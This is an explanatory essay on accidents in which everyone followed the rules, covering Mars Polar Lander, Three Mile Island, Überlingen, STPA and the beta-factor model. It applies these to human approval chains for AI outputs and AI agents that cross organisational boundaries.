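# Accidents in which everyone followed the rules: automation complacency, layered approval and human control of AI

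## How an accident can happen when everyone follows the rules

An accident without individual error is one in which each person followed the applicable rules and acted reasonably on the information they had. Engineers and sociologists have studied such accidents since the late 1970s, mostly in nuclear power, spaceflight, transport and the armed forces. Their work is relevant to any approval chain, the ordered set of people and machines whose approval is required before an action goes ahead. Organisations lengthen these chains because they believe each added approver is another chance to catch a mistake, but if a fatal mistake can get through when every approver does the job properly, the number of approvers is a poor guide to how much protection the chain gives, whether they are checking an engineer's work or an AI system's output.

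### Mars Polar Lander

The standard example is a spacecraft. NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth for the descent, as planned, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme for NASA, appointed a board to find out why. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board gave the most probable cause as a premature shutdown of the descent engines. The sequence ran like this:

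1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still on its parachute, the three landing legs unfolded. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The jolt of unfolding produced a brief false touchdown signal, which in tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row set a stored indicator for that leg to "true", so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to set it.
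3. The false signal died away, but no line of code set the indicator back to "false".
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown data. It first screened out broken sensors by checking whether any of them was showing touchdown at that moment. None was, so they all passed as healthy.
5. The conditions for engine cut-off were now complete: a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and the right altitude. The engines stopped, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

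The trigger was this sensitive because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown or the lander might tip over.

No part had broken. The engineers who built the legs knew about the false signal and regarded it as normal. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, therefore calls the loss a "component interaction accident", because the legs and the software each performed as specified but together destroyed the craft. JPL's board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". Leveson was judging the software against its own specification, and the board was judging it against the requirements for the whole system. Those requirements stated that the software must not use touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground, but engineers left that sentence out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. The specification kept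 four instructions: read every sensor 100 times a second, be able to do so before and after the cut-off logic is switched on, mark as bad any sensor showing touchdown at the moment of switching on, and cut the engines on two consecutive readings from any good sensor. The software did all four, so a programmer who worked from the specification and a tester who checked the program against it had both done their jobs as required.

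Later reviews and tests gave engineers several chances to find the fault. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. JPL nonetheless judged the review process well defined and the meetings well attended. In June 1998 a test team unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This might have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wrongly connected because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now worked, but nobody repeated the unfolding test. Another test simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software handled it correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design.

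The last chance to catch the fault came in the autumn of 1999, when the lander was already on its way to Mars. After a sister craft was lost that September, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to work through everything that could go wrong in the landing. A premature touchdown signal was on their list, but they had no concerns about it after the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described the software design and its testing. The fault came to light by chance, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go of it, and saw the engines cut out anyway.

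The board had "little doubt" about this cause but could not exclude others, because the lander sent no data during its descent. NASA's separate review agreed on the most probable cause, as its chairman told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

The best-known theory of such events came out of an accident twenty years earlier. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and about half its core melted. The reactor had two water circuits. One carried heat out of the core under high pressure, and the other used that heat to make steam for the turbine. *Book Review*, a university summary of the sociologist Charles Perrow's account, describes four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds. The pumps in the steam circuit stopped, probably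 because leaked water, perhaps a cup of it, had caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days before blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. Pressure in the core circuit rose, and a relief valve opened as it should to release it, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because it registered only the command to close and not the valve's position.

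Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. An automatic system began pumping in replacement water at 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators reduced the inflow of water because their training had conditioned them to keep the water in a tank called the pressurizer at its specified level. The pressurizer, normally about half full of steam, cushions the core circuit against shocks. If it fills with water, which operators call "going solid", a pressure wave can break pipes. The instruments showed the pressurizer filling up, and none showed the water level in the core. According to the manufacturer's training department, the operators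 also had instructions never to reduce the inflow during a leak, but they did not know that they had a leak. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) reports a Commission member's point that operators must decide whether to cut back before they can know that cutting back is wrong.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same choice in a similar incident in 1977, when they cut back the inflow. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then drafted a warning to all its customers, but colleagues held it up for months because they too feared that a plant following it would go solid. The company sent out the warning after the Three Mile Island accident. Some months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, with dangerous results, and experts revised the instructions back towards the old ones.

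The Commission still faulted the operators for "improper" decisions, but it also faulted deficient training, inadequate emergency procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Perrow argues that most such mistakes are "retrospective errors", which become errors only once somebody understands the accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes.

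By a normal accident, or system accident, Perrow meant one caused by the unforeseen interaction of several small failures in a system with two properties. One is interactive complexity: parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. It grows where equipment sits close together, where one component serves several functions, and where operators must infer the state of the process from indirect readings, as they did from the valve light. The other property is tight coupling: one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is no slack to stop a failure spreading. Nobody can pause the process or do the steps in another order, and the only spare capacity is what the designers put in beforehand. Perrow placed organisations and technologies on a chart with these two properties as its axes. A selection from it, as it appears in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents,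 Normal*:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research and development firms, government agencies with many goals |

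A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so it can fail disastrously, but people can understand why. In a university, events interact unpredictably, but somebody can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Only systems in the upper right cell combine unpredictable interactions with tight coupling. Perrow later suggested that global financial markets had recently joined the risky systems.

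Tight coupling and complexity call for opposite arrangements, which is a problem for anyone designing an approval chain. Tight coupling favours central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time for discussion. Complexity favours leaving decisions to the people nearest the equipment, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow found no clear way to have both short of massive redesign. He also thought that accidents in such systems are inevitable, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reject as too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. More important here, they point out that Perrow's accidents start from failures, however small, whereas an accident like that of Mars Polar Lander can happen when no part has failed.

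The psychologist James Reason shifted attention from the moment of an accident to the years before it. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes an organisation as a series of layers, from senior decisions through management and working conditions to the final defences, with weaknesses in each. An accident happens only when weaknesses in all the layers line up. Some weaknesses are active failures, such as an operator's slip, and do harm immediately. Others are latent conditions, such as the dropped sentence in the lander's specification. Earlier decisions create them, and they stay harmless until other events expose them. An industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 identified 387 root causes, and Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Among the causes that the analysis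 attributed to human performance, 43 per cent were deficient procedures or documentation and 16 per cent were failures to follow procedures. Reason acknowledged that his scheme was not yet a workable theory, and that it would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after an accident.

### Four classes of cause

Causes can be sorted into four classes based on these accounts. The classes apply to causes rather than to whole accidents, because one accident often has several causes.

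| Class | What happened | Evidence that places a cause here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component failure | A part did not meet its own specification in the conditions it was made for | Tests, data or wreckage showing the part out of specification | The relief valve at Three Mile Island |
| Broken rule | A person departed from a rule that colleagues were keeping | The written rule, proof that it applied and that the person knew it, and records of others keeping it | Feedwater pumps left out of service at Three Mile Island, possibly |
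| Drift | Practice had moved away from the rule, and everyone involved accepted it | Logs, waivers or testimony showing the same departure on many uneventful days, with superiors aware | The ferry at Zeebrugge |
| Rules followed | Each person kept the rules and acted reasonably on what they knew | The rules in force, a reconstruction of what each person could see, and others making the same choice in the same position | The cut in water flow at Three Mile Island; the lander's software |

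The word "possibly" is there because a broken rule and drift are hard to tell apart. Perrow reports that the plant had left three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal regulations. He also considers such lapses fairly normal in complex plants. If they were normal at this plant and its managers knew, the cause counts as drift. Investigators make the distinction harder because they examine departures from procedure on the day of an accident but seldom count the same departures on days when nothing went wrong.

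Drift happens when everyday practice gradually departs from written rules, in steps that everyone involved comes to accept. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until the doors were shut. Leveson recounts that he had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice, while the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light, so he could only assume they were closed.

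*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the classic account of drift. It examines the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986 with seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight through the proper procedure, so they came to accept more and more damage as normal. Perrow disagrees about the case and attributes the accident to large, avoidable mistakes.

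Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook traced how separate units had each adapted the written rules to their daily work until their practices were no longer compatible. Whether the helicopter pilots count as rule-breakers depends on a single fact. They had not switched to the radio frequency required in the zone, and the official chain of events stops there, which makes them look like rule-breakers. According to an independent account that Leveson cites, the American commander had exempted helicopters from that requirement to deal with a different safety concern, so the pilots were following orders.

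### Looking back as far as the designer

There may be no accidents in which everyone followed the rules. Somebody left a sentence out of the lander's software specification, and somebody decided that a light at Three Mile Island should show the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position. Anyone who traces an accident back as far as the designer will find an error, and Leveson adds that the search has no natural stopping point. Investigators tend to stop at an event that is familiar, correctable or politically acceptable.

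All of this is true, and it is the right way to think about preventing the next accident. One extra line of code fixed the fault for the following lander. But this way of thinking doesn't improve the approval chain, because it places the error where approvers can't catch it. By the time a designer's mistake reaches them, it is already part of the information they rely on. The 50 experts who reviewed the landing had listed the right danger, but they received a description of the software as its makers believed it to work. Ten more experts with the same description would have been no better able to find the error.

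With this reply, though, anyone who says "everyone followed the rules" has to specify which people and what period they mean. The reply also leaves open whether an approver should have asked for better evidence. A demonstration with a brief false signal, instead of a description, would have shown the experts the engines stopping. The people who write the rules for a review should decide beforehand whether it must include a demonstration.

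### When the thing to approve comes from a machine

In the cases so far, people mostly relied on other people's work, but people now increasingly rely on work done by machines. Reason observed in 1990 that cheap computing had left many operators with little to do except monitor a system and confirm that it stayed within limits. Three terms describe what can happen as a result.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system by a person who is supposed to monitor it, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what the system did not flag, rather than weigh the other evidence. A reviewer with this bias may look carefully and still follow the system. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the valve light and did not heed other indications.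 The light was a very simple automatic device, but their response to it had the form of automation bias. Experimenters have since measured both effects.

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. Mars Polar Lander had no human in the loop during its descent, and could not have had one, because it had only 50 milliseconds to cut the engines. People had given their approval on Earth, in the reviews. The term describes how a system is built and does not guarantee that the person looks at anything. If the rule requires only a signature, a reviewer who has stopped checking but still signs is following the rule.

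## Mapping who may approve what, and on what information

An approver can stop a harmful action only if they have the authority to stop it and enough information to recognise the harm. A list of required signatures shows neither, so the first step, before trusting an approval chain or adding to it, is to map what each approver can approve or stop and what information they have.

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for problems of this kind. She recalls being discouraged by about 2000 because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. People, machines and organisations have to keep a system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when they do not.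 The cause can be a broken part or an instruction that was correct under the rules but wrong in the circumstances.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the method as follows:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths or leaked data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. "Two aircraft are closer than the minimum separation" is a hazard. "The radio fails" is only one possible cause of it, and an analyst who starts from causes will overlook others.
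2. **Draw the control structure.** A controller, in STPA, is any person, organisation or machine that gives instructions. Arrows pointing down are instructions and arrows pointing up are feedback. For each controller the analyst also notes the picture of the world on which it acts. An arrow means only that somebody can send an instruction, not that anybody will obey it.
3. **List the unsafe instructions.** There are four types: an instruction not given when needed; given when harmful; given too early, too late or in the wrong order; and stopped too soon or continued too long. Each entry must state the circumstances, because nobody would design in an instruction that was always harmful. The analyst lists it even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work on the day.
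4. **Trace each one to its causes.** The main question is what false picture would make the instruction look right. The feedback behind that picture may be wrong, late, misread or missing from the design. Other possible causes are a breakdown, a bad procedure or a harmful instruction from another controller. The analyst also asks how a safe instruction could fail to take effect.

Thomas (2024) applies the last two steps to Mars Polar Lander. The unsafe instruction was to shut down the engine. The feedback behind it was a false touchdown signal, which created the false picture that the craft had landed.

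Some flaws are visible as soon as the drawing is made. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need, people who receive feedback but have no power to act on it, and controllers who can send conflicting instructions to the same place with no way of noticing. All three were present when two aircraft collided over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

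A Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and the Zurich air traffic centre was responsible for both. They collided near the town of Überlingen at 21:35:32 Universal Time, killing everyone on both planes. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

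Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and works independently of the ground. It first gives a traffic alert and then, if the danger continues, an advisory to climb or descend. The devices in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

The traffic alerts came 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had noticed the conflict, ordered the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. He finished speaking at 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's pilots were pushing the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory in the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory in the Boeing. The Boeing's crew descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the climb advisory, and the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding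 us down". The controller had heard no acknowledgement, so he repeated his order at 21:35:03, and the Tupolev kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

Drawn as a control structure, the situation looked like this:

| Controller | Authority | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller, Zurich | Could order either aircraft to change height | A radar picture, renewed every 12 seconds | Any TCAS advisory, unless a crew reported it |
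| TCAS | Could advise its own crew to climb or descend | Position and height of the other aircraft | The controller's orders |
| Tupolev crew | Flew their own aircraft | The controller's order and their own advisory | The Boeing's advisory |
| Boeing crew | Flew their own aircraft | Their own advisory and, by radio, the controller's orders to the Tupolev | Which instruction the Tupolev's crew was following |
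| Air traffic controllers, Karlsruhe | None here without Zurich's agreement | Both aircraft on radar, and a conflict alarm | Whether Zurich had noticed |

The first two rows show the conflict of authority. The Zurich controller and TCAS could both instruct the Tupolev's crew, but neither received the other's instructions. The controller could learn of a TCAS advisory only if a crew reported it by radio. Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a controller must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, but the Tupolev's crew never made that report. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, as soon as the radio channel was free, but the controller did not hear them. TCAS equipment included an automatic link that could have sent advisories to controllers, but nobody had activated it.

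Either authority alone would probably have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran simulations and found that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. If the Boeing had carried no TCAS, it would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow a TCAS advisory or a controller when the two conflicted. ICAO warned pilots in one document not to manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but in another it left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most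 important means of avoiding a collision, and it listed the climb advisory under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". On another page, it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had identified this conflict almost four years before the accident. In October 1998 they issued training guidance that advised pilots to follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's. The manual that the Tupolev's crew used did not include this advice.

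### The unsafe instructions and the pictures behind them

All four types of unsafe instruction occurred that night:

| Type | What happened | Picture of the world | Why nothing corrected it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Karlsruhe sent no warning to the aircraft on the emergency frequency | Correct: the controllers there saw the conflict | They had to coordinate with Zurich first, and could not get through |
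| Given when harmful | Zurich repeated the order to descend | The Boeing was staying at 36,000 feet | Radar did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, and no link carried the advisories to Zurich |
| Given too late | Zurich first ordered the descent at 21:34:49, a minute too late for a normal descent to keep the required separation | Nothing needed attention | The visual conflict alert was off, and the only controller was busy with another aircraft |
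| Continued too long | The Tupolev's pilots held their descent for most of the last 36 seconds | The Boeing was still at 36,000 feet, so going down was safe | The controller's second order seemed to confirm the first, and he placed the Boeing on the wrong side |

The Karlsruhe row is an exception to the usual search for a false picture. The controllers there had the best information but no authority to use it, so more alarms would have changed nothing. Their conflict alarm went off at 21:33:24, 25 seconds before Zurich's last chance to order a normal descent, and they tried to telephone Zurich eleven times. They could have broadcast a general warning, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area. BFU could not determine whether either aircraft was listening to the emergency frequency, so a broadcast might not have helped.

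### Sorting the causes

Überlingen is harder to classify than a simple clash between two instructions because staffing and maintenance also contributed. Technicians reconfiguring Zurich's systems that night had disabled the visual alert that normally appears two minutes before aircraft come too close, and had cut the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers had received a memorandum saying that they would be working in a fallback mode, but it did not state that they would lose the alert. The controller on duty had not read the written instructions, although he was required to. While his colleague rested, he had to guide a delayed airliner into Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, and he tried seven times to reach that airport on a faulty backup telephone. An audible conflict alarm went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

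The causes fall into all four classes. The faulty backup telephone was a component failure. Zurich's manual required coordination with neighbouring centres when the main lines were shut off. Whoever shut them off without it broke a rule, unless such omissions were usual there, in which case it was drift. The night staffing is a much clearer case of drift. Two controllers were on the roster, but for years one of them had gone to rest when traffic was light, and managers knew this and tolerated it. The Boeing's crew and the controllers in Karlsruhe followed the rules.

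The Tupolev's crew obeyed one part of their manual and broke another, but "rules followed" is the better description because the order to descend reached them first and their manual gave it high priority. Evidence of what other crews trained on the same manual did in the same position would make this judgement firmer.

Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* presented the accident as primarily human error. That matches the two immediate causes BFU listed, the controller's late order and the crew's descent against the TCAS advisory. BFU also listed systemic causes, including contradictory rules on TCAS and the tolerated night staffing. An organisation that acted only on the immediate causes would retrain a controller and some pilots, but the controller and TCAS could still each instruct the same crew without information about the other's instructions.

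### What fault trees and event chains leave out

Engineers often analyse safety with a fault tree. They start from an accident, work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and combine the probabilities. A simple tree for a mid-air collision might require both the controller and TCAS to fail. Leveson and Thomas object that this kind of analysis assumes failures are random and parts work independently, which suits simple machinery better than people and software. At Überlingen the controller did give an order, though a late one, and TCAS worked as designed, but the two conflicted and the aircraft collided. An analyst could add a branch for the case where both work and disagree, but would have to think of it separately, because searching for failures does not reveal it.

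Event chains, the familiar form of an accident narrative, have a different weakness. An investigator can stop at one explanation and leave the other problems uncorrected. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives the example of an American Airlines 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot then typed "R" into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. These events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between them, any of which completes the chain. Among them are that the pilot did not verify the entry, that the printed chart identified Rozo as "R" while the computer required the full name, and that no worldwide standard covered navigation databases.

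### What STPA costs and cannot guarantee

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, for much less time and money. In some comparisons the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. These results are encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at workshops on it. In slides on subsea equipment, Kim cites a trial by Japan's space agency on an uncrewed spacecraft, in which STPA found everything in the fault tree and further hazards from design flaws and software errors. Finding more hazards prevents more accidents only if somebody acts on them.

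Thomas (2024) warns newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to do this analysis well. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for the fourth step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe instruction "provably complete", but this applies only to the types, and an analyst can still miss a cause or leave a controller off the drawing. An analyst who mapped Zurich from its official roster would also have drawn two controllers at night, when in practice one worked while the other rested.

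STPA is also a worst-case method and produces no probabilities. It can show that two authorities may conflict, but not how often they will, or how much an extra approver would reduce the risk. It does not settle which authority should prevail, so the people who run the system have to decide that and write it into every manual.

### AI agents that cross organisational boundaries

The same map works for AI agents, which are language models that plan a step, carry it out with software tools, observe the result and repeat. An agent is a controller in the STPA sense, since it gives instructions on the basis of some picture of the world. The difficulty comes when agents belonging to different organisations deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, sort such systems into three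 tiers by how much common governance the agents share. The third column below adds the question that Überlingen raises about information:

| Tier | Who holds authority | Who sees the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance, such as an insurer's internal claims system | One organisation, over every agent | That organisation, if it collects the feedback |
| Federated governance, such as a marketplace that several firms share | Each firm over its own agents, under agreed rules | Nobody, unless the rules give someone the task and the data |
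| Open environments, such as the public internet | No central authority | Nobody |

Überlingen most resembles the federated tier. Two airlines and several national air traffic services operated under common international rules, which were supposed to compensate for the lack of a single organisation controlling everything. The rules failed where they contradicted one another and where they left Karlsruhe unable to act.

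Suppose an insurer's agent arranges a car repair with a garage's agent, which orders parts through a supplier's agent. An employee of the insurer must approve the repair. On the map, this person has authority over one of the three agents and knows about the other two only what the garage's agent passes on. The four types of unsafe instruction give the insurer specific things to check, such as whether a withdrawn approval reaches the supplier's agent in time to stop the order, and whether the job returns to the employee if the garage's agent changes it after approval. The insurer needs an agreement with the garage and the supplier about who can halt the order and who must be informed, because it can't settle these points by improving its own approval screen.

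In open environments there may be nobody to make such an agreement with. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, and that no existing actor is responsible for some risks. They selected their risks according to current evidence and don't claim the list is complete, so an organisation can't assume a risk is covered because the framework omits it. It can, however, find out before deployment which tier its agent will work in. If the harm it fears would arise among agents it doesn't govern, a second approver on its own staff would, like the first, have authority only over the organisation's own agent. The organisation would do better to restrict what the agent may do, or not to deploy it there.

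## Calculating how much protection each extra approval adds

A map of an approval chain shows who could stop a harmful action, but not how often they would. To estimate that, an analyst needs each approver's miss rate (the share of wrong or harmful items they let through) and some idea of how often the approvers miss the same items. This overlap is easy to leave out, and in the example below, omitting it makes a chain look twenty times safer than it is.

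The miss rates in the example are illustrative round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Calculating the protection in a real approval chain would require measured rates.

### When approvals multiply

Suppose three people review every request, any one of them can stop it, and each misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first reviewer lets 100 through. The second misses 10 per cent of those, which leaves 10, and the third lets one of the 10 through. The three together therefore miss 0.1 per cent of harmful requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

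This is correct if the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a request the first missed than any other request. But the 100 requests that got past the first reviewer are not a random selection. Some got through because the reviewer was tired, and the next person may well catch them. Others got through because an invoice was a good forgery or the customer database was wrong, and they will look just as convincing to the next person.

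### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for a shared reason, such as the same wrong database. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in a handbook for its risk analysts. The model splits the probability Q that a component fails into two parts. A fraction β (beta) of the failures has a shared cause and disables every component together, and the rest happen separately:

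Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q

Three reviewers all miss a harmful request if the shared cause occurs or if each of them misses it separately. The chain's miss rate is therefore roughly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

Suppose each of the three reviewers still misses 10 per cent of errors, and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause. The chance that all three miss an error because of the shared cause is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each reviewer misses the other 0.08 separately, so the chance that all three do so is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.0005. The chain therefore misses about 2 per cent of errors, nearly all of them from the shared cause.

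Now suppose each reviewer also relaxes because two others will check, and so misses 30 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for that case, then again with half the misses shared.

| Assumptions | Each reviewer misses | Shared part | All three miss separately | Chain misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A fifth of misses shared | 10% | 0.2 × 10% = 2% | 0.08³ = 0.05% | about 2% |
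| A fifth shared, reviewers relax | 30% | 0.2 × 30% = 6% | 0.24³ = 1.4% | about 7% |
| Half shared, reviewers relax | 30% | 0.5 × 30% = 15% | 0.15³ = 0.3% | about 15% |

The last chain is worse than one careful reviewer who works alone and misses 10 per cent. Once three reviewers have relaxed and each misses 30 per cent, they do no better than that one person even if only about 30 per cent of their misses, rather than half, have a shared cause.

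The model also shows when to stop adding reviewers. With a 10 per cent miss rate and a fifth of misses shared, one reviewer misses 10 per cent, two miss 2.6 per cent, three miss 2.05 per cent and four miss 2.00 per cent. No number of reviewers can get below 2 per cent, so after the second, it is better to spend money on reducing the shared cause. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, draws the same conclusion for spacecraft and other equipment, where adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually helps little. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all equipment failures, but there is no reason to expect the same fraction among people who read the same file.

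The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause makes every reviewer fail, and ignores cases in which only two out of three fail. The NRC considers it suitable when data are scarce or a simple approach is enough. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model for its own plant models. That model is based on a count of past failures, broken down by the share that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. An organisation could make the same count for its reviewers by planting known errors in the work they review and recording how many people missed each one.

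### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

His first is shared failure. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length, is a spare aircraft engine. It keeps the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Boeing used a calculation of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. This example is more pessimistic than the beta-factor model, in which a superfluous reviewer neither helps nor harms. Among guards, the equivalent is a recruit who works for the attackers.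 In an approval chain, it could be a senior approver whose signature the others treat as settling the matter.

The second reason is shirking. Backup machines are unaware of one another, but people know that they have colleagues and may leave the work to them. Sagan illustrated this with a model in which a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how the loss is modelled. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the decline almost disappears:

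| Number of guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan: subtract 15 points each time | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.85 each time | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

Bunn finds his version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. He also describes effects in the opposite direction. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so reinforcements can make each one more effective, and a larger force can require that nobody handles anything critical alone. His main point is that nobody had published data on the shape of the curve, although mock attacks on nuclear plants could supply some.

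Sagan's third reason is that people take more risks when they feel protected. He uses this to explain the space shuttle *Challenger* accident, as an alternative to Vaughan's account of drift. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second as a backup. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at the manufacturer at first wanted to postpone it because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, so the backup had the same weakness as the first.

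A miss rate does not measure this third effect. If two extra approvers cut the share of harmful requests that get through from 10 to 2 per cent, but people then submit five times as many harmful requests because they count on the approvers to catch them, the same number get through as before.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) objected that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) used a computer simulation to test all three mechanisms. Shared failure alone was enough to make extra guards counterproductive, while greater risk-taking alone was not. Shirking led to wasted effort and made shared failure worse. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what follows from them but not whether real guards behave that way. Sagan's argument establishes that adding people can backfire, but experiments are needed to find out how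 often it does.

### Experiments on shared checking

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two on a simulated flight. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. On average they overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number.

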